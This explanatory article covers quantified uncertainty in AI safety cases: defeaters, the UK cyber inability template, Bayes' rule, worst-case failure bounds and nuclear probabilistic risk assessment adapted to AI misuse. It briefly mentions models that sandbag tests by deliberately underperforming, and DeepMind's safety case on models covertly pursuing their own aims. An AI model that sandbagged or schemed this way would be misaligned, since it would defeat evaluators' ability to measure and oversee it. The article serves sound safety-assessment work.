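# Quantified uncertainty in AI safety cases

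## Safety cases and the doubt that a yes-or-no claim leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies and public bodies write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and often submit them to a regulator who can stop the activity if the case is poor. Since 2024, researchers have also drafted safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and some AI developers have adopted the idea in their safety policies.

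The main conclusion of a safety case is usually a statement that is either true or false, but the evidence seldom settles which. Quantifying the uncertainty means stating the probability that the conclusion is true and showing how that probability follows from the doubts about each part of the argument.

### Origins

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every plant to hold a licence. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still applies licence conditions that require an adequate safety case and periodic review of it.

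Outside the nuclear industry, the idea of a safety case came from dissatisfaction with detailed rules. In 1972, a British committee under Lord Robens reported that such rules had not made workplaces safe. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives the committee's two reasons: rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and lawmaking took so long that many rules were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The alternative was to make whoever creates a risk responsible for analysing and controlling it.

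*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) recounts how the practice then spread in response to accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. In 1988 a disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

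The argument itself became more formal over the same period. In the 1970s, a safety case had to explain how the design and the tests together made the system safe. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers in the 1990s began to set out that explanation as a tree of claims supported by evidence, and developed notations to draw these trees.

A written safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with an independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers".

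### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the conclusion. The author argues for it from subclaims, which may rest on further subclaims. The lowest subclaims rest on evidence, such as test results, expert opinion or records of past incidents.

A side-claim is a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be valid. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer that claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The developer bases this claim on how long each of three activities takes. The conclusion follows only if staff start each activity as soon as the previous one ends. This condition is the side-claim, and it is easy to overlook if it isn't written down.

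A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as an outside team using the supposedly harmless model to break into a network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a bug in the program that graded the test. An undercutting defeater is a reason why sound evidence does not support the claim, such as test tasks that look nothing like a real network.

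### The UK template for a cyber inability argument

In November 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published a template for a safety case about hacking, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm in question. The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

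Two subclaims support it. Subclaim C2.1 is that the system, even without safeguards, would not raise attackers to a higher skill level in conventional cyberattacks. Subclaim C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

The argument for C2.1 connects the claim to test results in several steps. The developer first lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and tries to exploit them. The concern is that the AI system raises this person's ability to that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with simple attacks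 is unlikely to help with hard ones.

No one can run real attacks on infrastructure as a test, so the developer uses proxy tasks instead. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer sets a score that corresponds to the apprentice's level, and evaluators check that the AI system scores below it. Each stage depends on a side-claim, and each has at least one known defeater.

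| Step of the argument | Side-claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks | A system that fails the tasks could not help the attacker in reality | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks at which the system does badly |
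| From proxy tasks to test results | The tests brought out the system's full capability | A hostile state may have better data for fine-tuning the system than the evaluators have |

The side-claim in the last row concerns capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance during testing. Elicitation falls short if the evaluators do too little or if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms.

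The template offers evidence directly for C2.2: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The objection is a good one because the claim is that there is no risk of a novel attack, and all three items describe what the developer would do after one had appeared. Goemans and colleagues add two defeaters: harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

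The inability argument for hacking no longer works for the strongest models. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. C2.1 has to hold without safeguards, so a developer could hardly claim it for such a model and would have to base the safety case on the safeguards instead. The template is still usable for weaker systems, and it remains the most fully worked public example of an inability argument.

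### What "true" leaves out

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template uses binary claims and treats a substantiated claim as 100% true, although in practice developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. They suggest assigning a probability to each claim and carrying the probabilities through the structure.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that tolerates a risk score of up to 0.25. It considers a new system acceptable because testing and field data put the system's score at 0.18. Suppose the score were the share of tests that the system failed. Nine failures in 50 tests would give 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.10 to 0.31, well over the limit. With 900 failures in 5,000 tests, the score would be the same but the interval would be 0.17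 to 0.19. The organisation would call the system acceptable in both cases, so the verdict alone doesn't show how uncertain the score is.

The strength of evidence also depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks. They judged that the same tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual deployment, which is the claim the deployment's safety depends on.

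A list of claims all marked "true" doesn't help a developer decide where to work next. If the doubt about emergency procedures is 1% and the doubt about elicitation is 20%, another month on the procedures is close to wasted. The list also doesn't let anyone compare two safety cases, such as one that rests on a single automated test suite and another that adds a trial with human participants. Barrett and colleagues name both of these uses for a number, and a third, telling when the safety work has gone far enough.

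The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's test results approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold then matter more. A yes-or-no claim leaves out this difference, since it counts as true whether the model is far below the threshold or just below it.

Words could express some of the doubt that a yes-or-no claim leaves out. When weighing evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numerical values. But a long argument needs a rule for combining such ratings, and there is none for working out what four "highs" and a "medium" amount to. Goemans and colleagues have a reservation about measuring the risk of harm, which is a different quantity from confidence in a claim. They kept the threshold of acceptable risk qualitative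 because tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field does not have.

### The probability that the calculation needs

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and it has two common meanings. The first is long-run frequency. If a model solves a hacking task in 30 of 100 attempts, 0.3 is an estimate of the share it would solve in a very long series of attempts. The second is degree of belief. No series of attempts exists for the claim that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks, so an evaluator who gives that claim a probability of 0.8 is expressing a degree of belief. The evaluator should then regard 80 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the claim is true. Confidence in a safety case is also a degree of belief, and doubt is one minus confidence, so a confidence of 0.8 leaves a doubt of 0.2.

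How often something has happened can inform how strongly we believe it will happen again. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a guide to the future, it is reasonable to be 95% confident in the next forecast of sunshine.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose that in its 100 attempts the model found the weakness 40 times, and in 30 of those went on to exploit it. The probability of exploitation given discovery is 30/40, or 0.75, although the probability of exploitation overall is 0.3. In symbols:

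P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent. If each of two monitors misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of the attacks that get past the first, one in 20 gets past both, which is five times as many.

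Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence E should change confidence in a claim C:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the prior, the confidence before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the posterior, the confidence afterwards. Let C be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, with a prior of 0.7, and let E be a low test score. A model without the skill scores low with probability 0.95, and a model with it scores low with probability 0.3, because testing sometimes fails to elicit the skill. The posterior is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.09), or about 0.88. If elicitation is so poor that a model with the skill would score low with probability 0.8, the posterior is only 0.73. For a given prior, the posterior depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This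 ratio is about 3.2 with the better testing and 1.2 with the worse.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning chance variation in the world, or epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge about the world. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, its true success rate is somewhere between about 21% and 39%. That range is epistemic uncertainty, and 10,000 attempts with the same share of successes would narrow it to between 29% and 31%. More testing would not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty about whether the next attempt succeeds, which would still have a chance of about three in ten.

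### From a claim to a decision

Putting a probability on a top claim such as the one in the UK template takes seven tasks, in this order:

1. Define the number. "Unacceptable cyber risk" has to become a statement about a given amount of harm, over a given period, from a given use.
2. Model the routes to harm, from the attacker's first request to the damage, with the safeguards that could interrupt each route.
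3. Put probabilities on the evidence, and decide which test results can support one at all.
4. Combine these probabilities, step by step, into a figure for the top claim.
5. Allow for dependence. If every test used the same elicitation method, one flaw in that method weakens all the results together.
6. Check the result, by seeing how far it moves when the inputs change and whether other assessors arrive at something similar.
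7. Decide whether to deploy the system, add safeguards, test further or hold it back, given how much confidence the possible harm demands.

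## Deciding what the number is a probability of

A safety case can contain both a probability of harm, stated in its claim, and an assessor's confidence that the claim is true, so defining the number means distinguishing the two. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. An assessor could be 99% or 60% confident in that claim without any change to its wording.

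*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) contrasts 99.9% confidence that a system has no critical faults with a claim that its reliability is better than 99.9%. Confusing the two can lead to a large error. Suppose the system will run 10,000 times. If its reliability is exactly 99.9%, it will fail about ten times, and at least one failure is almost certain. If the assessor is 99.9% confident that the system has no critical faults, the chance of any critical failure in the 10,000 runs is at most 0.1%.

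### Internal and external assessment

Bloomfield and Rushby call it internal assessment when the probability is part of the top claim. The evidence and subclaims must then contain probabilities too, and each step of the argument needs a theory for carrying them up to the next claim, such as a statistical method that turns test counts into a failure rate. Some nuclear systems have safety cases of this type. Their top claim gives a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen use.

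In an external assessment, the top claim, such as "the system is correct", contains no probability. The assessor starts from confidence in the evidence and judges, from outside the argument, how probable the claim is.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest that a safety case could put aleatoric uncertainty inside the claim and epistemic uncertainty outside it. For example, a developer might claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard succeed. That rate covers chance variation between attempts. An assessor might be only 90% confident in the claim for a different reason, such as doubt that the testers were as skilled as real attackers.

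A developer can also justify a probability indirectly, by following a standard. The aviation software standard DO-178C has several levels of rigour. Level A is suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion, and Level D for one in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so its developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

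Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants to make a strong case for a particular failure rate to state the rate in the claim itself and argue for it there. They regard figures given outside the claim as much more approximate.

### Four kinds of claim

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the claims in a safety case into four kinds by how much probability each contains. The table pairs their examples with claims about AI.

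| Kind of claim | Bloomfield and Rushby's example | A claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The implementation is correct with respect to its specification | The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks |
| Qualitative, about a matter of chance | The new system will be no less reliable than the old | The system is at least as safe as the previous version on misuse benchmarks |
| Quantitative, about a matter of chance | Reliability is better than x | The probability of cyber misuse harm above a stated sum is no more than Z% |
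| About confidence | 95% confidence that reliability is better than x | 95% confidence that the probability of such harm is no more than Z% |

The unconditional AI claim is subclaim C2.2 of the UK template. A single exception would make it false, so confidence in it means confidence that there are no exceptions.

The comparative claim comes from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which recommends such claims when nobody can quantify absolute safety. A comparison is easier to support, but by itself it gives no probability of harm. If the previous version had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster, a new version with the same chance would satisfy the claim.

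The quantitative claim follows wording that Barrett and colleagues propose, and the last row adds a confidence level to it. One safety case can contain all four kinds of claim. An assessor can also attach an external confidence to any of them, although Bloomfield and Rushby consider this redundant for a claim that already includes a confidence level.

### Strong claims and weak claims

The same evidence can support a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence. Barrett and colleagues describe choosing between these as a strategic decision for the developer. "The deployed system does not pose any cyber risk" is a very strong claim, and few assessors would put much confidence in it. A claim that the probability of a given amount of damage is below some limit is weaker, but an assessor could be more confident in it.

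The builders of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor faced this choice in the early 1990s, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The reactor's emergency shutdown software originally needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

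Nobody at Sizewell said how much confidence was enough. Bishop and colleagues recall the reasoning as roughly that, if people were reasonably confident of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. A study group set up after the licensing discussed a principle that confidence should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to complement the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, but no one had adopted it by 2011. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, set failure probabilities for each of its levels but gave no guidance on how confident an assessor had to be that a system met them.

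### The worst case for the next use

Bishop and colleagues worked out when the Sizewell reasoning is justified. Let P be the system's true probability of failure on demand, which the assessor does not know. The assessor states only that, with confidence 1 − x, P is no greater than y, which leaves a doubt of x that P is greater.

For this assessor, the chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average of P over all the values it might have, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks each one is. The stated belief fixes only one point of that distribution. To find the worst case, move all the probability as far towards failure as the belief allows:

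- The share 1 − x lies somewhere between 0 and y, so put all of it at y.
- The share x lies somewhere between y and 1, so put all of it at 1, which means a system that fails every time.

The average is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, so that x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. This is roughly 100 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would lower the bound only to 0.01001, whereas halving the doubt would lower it to 0.0051.

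The bound is always larger than the doubt, however strong the claim. The Sizewell assessors would have needed 99.91% confidence in a figure of 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

The formula also helps in choosing between a strong claim and a weak one. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 representative demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001. The same statistical method gives the confidence for other claims:

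| Claim: failure probability is below | Confidence | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0.63 |
| 0.0005 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.011 |
| 0.002 | 99.99% | 0.0021 |

The claim with the lowest failure probability gives the worst guarantee. Raising the claimed probability improves the guarantee until doubt about the claim is negligible, which happens here at about 0.002. Raising it further makes the guarantee worse again, because the guarantee is an upper bound that can never be lower than the claimed probability.

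### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Bishop and colleagues thought this bound too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone. It allows for the possibility that the system fails every time, which a single success would rule out. Even a short record of success therefore lowers the bound sharply. In one of their examples, 50 demands without a failure cut it from 0.0105 to 0.0006. The lower bound holds only if the demands are representative of real use and the testers notice every failure.

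Thousands of harmless conversations show that a chatbot does not fail on every request. But if none of the users was a skilled attacker, those conversations show very little about how the chatbot would respond to one. For requests from skilled attackers, the worst case may be the only bound an assessor can defend.

The bound is also too pessimistic if someone applies it separately to each of many demands, because the doubt is about a single fact, whether the claim is true. Suppose x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001. If the claim is true, which has a probability of 0.99, the system gets through 1,000 demands with a probability of at least 0.90, so the overall chance of success is at least 0.89. Applying a 0.0101 chance of failure separately to each demand would instead give almost no chance of getting through them all. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assessor has to work out the worst case afresh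 for each quantity of interest.

### When the argument may be wrong

An assessor who can estimate how dangerous the system would be if the safety argument were wrong does not have to assume certain failure. The overall risk is then:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the confidence that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Bloomfield and Rushby credit this reasoning to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018). The worst-case bound is the special case where R(ok) = y and R(not ok) = 1.

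Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, and an assessor is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the assessor thinks the chance is one in a hundred. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000, which is about 500 times the developer's figure. If the developer lowered its figure to one in a billion and the assessor's doubt stayed at 5%, the overall risk would hardly change.

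*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. In its example, a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

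A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is an optimistic assumption for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which estimated the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw, far larger than the risk being estimated.

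The Brookhaven argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same type, but people could only observe a universe in which their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument doesn't mean the system is dangerous, and the result depends heavily on R(not ok).

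R(not ok) is usually the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because the argument that would have been used to estimate it has failed. The developer can still reduce it. RobotCorp's safety case includes changes to the robots so that they can withstand harmful code that gets past the other controls. These changes lower the risk even if the argument about the coding agent is wrong, provided that the same mistake does not undermine both the argument and the changes.

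Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as easily lower an estimate as raise it. But when the original estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises it. For a moderate risk the correction hardly matters, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

### Why severe harms demand very small doubt

The more severe the harm, the lower the probability that a regulator or company will tolerate. The second term of the formula cannot exceed that limit, so the doubt can be no larger than the limit divided by R(not ok). If R(not ok) is 1 in 100, the doubt can be at most 1% for a limit of 1 in 10,000 and at most 0.01% for a limit of 1 in a million. To meet the stricter limit, the assessor must be at least 99.99% confident in the argument.

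The guidance for airliners sets a probability of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if every faulty system is bound to fail, an assessor would need 99.9999999% confidence that the system has no faults to support that figure. They call this "completely implausible".

They find a more achievable target in the underlying rule that no such failure should be expected in the whole working life of an aircraft type. If an assessor is 90% confident that the type has no critical faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it never suffers a critical failure, however many flights it makes. This is not enough for a regulator who approves many types, since about one in ten would have a critical fault. The regulator also needs evidence that any remaining faults rarely cause failures.

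### A claim that can bear a number

A claim needs six parts before anyone can put a meaningful probability on it. They fit into one sentence:

*We are [confidence] confident that, over [period], the probability that [system], used for [use], causes [harm] is below [threshold].*

The RobotCorp case supplies five of them.

| Part | RobotCorp's safety case |
|---|---|
| System | Google's Gemini 2.5 model with RobotCorp's own software around it, its permissions and the controls that monitor it |
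| Use | Writing and submitting code for robots that work alongside people |
| Period | Three months |
| Harm | Unacceptable harm, defined by a quantified threshold |
| Threshold | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence | Not stated |

The description of the system has to cover changes made during the period. At RobotCorp, moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would require a new validation before the agent could add code to the products again. The threshold also has to match the period. A 1 in 10,000 chance over three months is a demanding target, but if the same figure applied to each request, an agent that handled a million requests would cause about 100 harmful events.

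Barrett and colleagues acknowledge open defeaters of their own case, including that it has no stated confidence and no derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which had a similar gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that it did not analyze how much confidence its claims needed. The reviewers recommend asking every developer how confident it is in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest.

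Leaving out the confidence can hide most of the risk. Suppose RobotCorp's assessor were 95% confident that the probability of harm is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, and put it at 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall probability of harm could then be about 6 in 10,000, six times the threshold. To keep the overall figure below 1 in 10,000, the company could argue for a threshold of 1 in 20,000 and gather enough evidence to justify 99.5% confidence in it.

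## Modelling the routes from failure to harm with nuclear risk assessment

RobotCorp's safety case gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 but no derivation. To derive such a figure, an assessor has to list the ways harm could occur and estimate how likely each one is. Nuclear engineers have done this for reactors since the 1970s using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and what harm it does.

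### From a power cut to a damaged core

Analysts begin with initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to an accident if nothing stopped them. Typical examples are a broken pipe, a fire and the loss of grid power. The analysts estimate a frequency for each, such as once in 20 years.

They then draw an event tree, which starts at the initiating event and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. In a simplified example with invented figures, a plant needs electricity to cool its core. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators should start. If they don't, batteries keep the cooling going for eight hours, and the core overheats unless the grid comes back in that time.

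| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.05 × 0.9981 | 0.0499 | Core safe |
| Emergency power fails, grid returns within eight hours | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.9 | 0.0000855 | Core safe |
| Emergency power fails, grid stays down | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.1 | 0.0000095 | Core damage |

Core damage by this route would happen about once in 105,000 years. Each probability in the tree is conditional on the events before it. The 0.1 is the chance that the grid stays down for eight hours given that emergency power has failed, and it would be higher if a storm could cause both the long grid outage and the emergency power failure.

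The figure of 0.0019 for emergency power comes from a fault tree. To build one, analysts start from a failure and work backwards to its causes. They join the causes with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. In this plant, either generator can supply all the power, but both depend on the same cooling pump. Emergency power therefore fails if both generators fail or if the pump fails.

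Each of these combinations is a minimal cut set, a set of failures just sufficient to cause the larger failure. If each generator fails to start 3% of the time, independently of the other, both fail with a probability of 0.0009. If the pump fails with a probability of 0.001, the total probability of the larger failure is about 0.0019.

Engineers can use the cut sets to see where an improvement would help. Adding a third generator would lower the total only to about 0.001, because a pump failure would still disable all three, and adding a second pump instead would lower it only to about 0.0009. Doing both would lower it to about 0.00003. A pump failure that disables every generator is a simple example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

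### From core damage to consequences

Nuclear PRA has three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage. Level 2 estimates whether the containment building holds and how much radioactive material escapes if it doesn't. Level 3 estimates the consequences, which depend on the weather, the evacuation and how many people live nearby. If the containment fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, the plant in the example has a major release about once in a million years.

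Most safety tests of frontier AI stop well short of Level 3. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that an AI model's capabilities are sources of risk, and that capability scores are inputs to a risk model rather than its output. The damage from a model that can write a working exploit, for example, also depends on who uses the exploit, against whom, and how good the target's defences are.

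The inputs at every level are uncertain, so analysts give each one a distribution instead of a single value. They might think a generator most likely fails 3% of the time but allow for anything from 1% to 9%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is.

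The draws have to account for dependence between inputs. If both generators are the same model and nobody knows its failure rate, each run should use the same failure rate for both. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes the same procedure for AI scenarios, including the choice of a dependence model. The results can give the probability that losses exceed a threshold, or the average loss in the worst cases.

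### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction.

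The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". Its reasons included limited data on component failures, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and faulty statistics. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

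Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident supported that finding, so the study's ranking of causes was useful even though its overall figure was in doubt.

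Experience since then has not settled whether that figure was right. American reactors of the types in the study have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%. If it were ten times higher, at 1 in 2,000, the chance of no more than one would be about 29%. The record is compatible with both frequencies.

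The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. It carried uncertainty through the whole calculation, including the behaviour of the containment and the size of the release. Where data were missing, it used distributions from panels of experts. Reviewers had criticised the use of expert judgement in a 1987 draft, so the final version followed a formal elicitation procedure and documented the experts' reasoning. The study divided each distribution into equally probable slices and sampled from every slice, which covers the full range in fewer runs.

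The results were distributions too. For accidents that began inside the Surry plant, the median frequency of core damage was about 1 in 43,000 per year and the mean about 1 in 25,000. The 90% range ran from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 7,700.

### Fixed rules beside the probabilities

Nuclear regulators kept their older, deterministic analysis after adopting PRA. It requires the operator to show that the plant survives a prescribed set of accidents under pessimistic assumptions, however unlikely those accidents are. One deterministic rule, the single-failure criterion, requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. The NRC's 1995 policy on PRA describes it as a complement to deterministic analysis.

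A single-failure rule is worth keeping alongside PRA because a PRA includes only the sequences its analysts thought of, at frequencies they may have got wrong. Requiring every safety system to tolerate a failure gives some protection against causes that nobody listed. PRA shows which accidents deserve the most attention, and it can reveal combinations of failures that the rule does not cover.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five sectors combine deterministic and probabilistic requirements. They want the same combination for AI but doubt that current models can meet the deterministic requirements, because developers do not design a model's internal logic and can't fully inspect it. Developers can still impose fixed rules on the system around the model. For example, RobotCorp could require two separate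 checks before any code reaches a robot, regardless of either check's estimated failure rate.

### A three-step misuse route

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a simple breakdown of a misuse scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Suppose an assessor considers one type of attack over one year. The assessor's median estimate for each of the three factors is 1 in 100, with a 5% chance that the true value is above 1 in 10. The assessor describes each factor with a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as it is to be less than one tenth of it.

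Multiplying the medians gives one in a million. To find the spread, work with natural logarithms. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. If the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation for the product is 1.40 × √3, or about 2.42. Two results follow:

95th percentile / median = e^(1.645 × 2.42) ≈ 54

mean / median = e^(2.42² / 2) ≈ 19

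| Figure for the whole route | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 53,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 18,500 |

A single-figure estimate could be any of these, and the choice can decide whether the estimate meets a limit. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the median would be a tenth of the limit, but the mean would be almost twice the limit, and the true value would have a 17% chance of exceeding it. The mean is the right figure for the probability that harm occurs, as in the worst-case calculation for the next use. A small share of high values largely determines the mean, and about 89% of the distribution lies below it.

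Using experts' best guesses can make the understatement far worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) cites evidence that experts tend to report the mode, or most probable value, of their distribution. In this example the mode of each factor is 0.14%. Multiplying three modes gives about 1 in 360 million, nearly 7,000 times lower than the mean.

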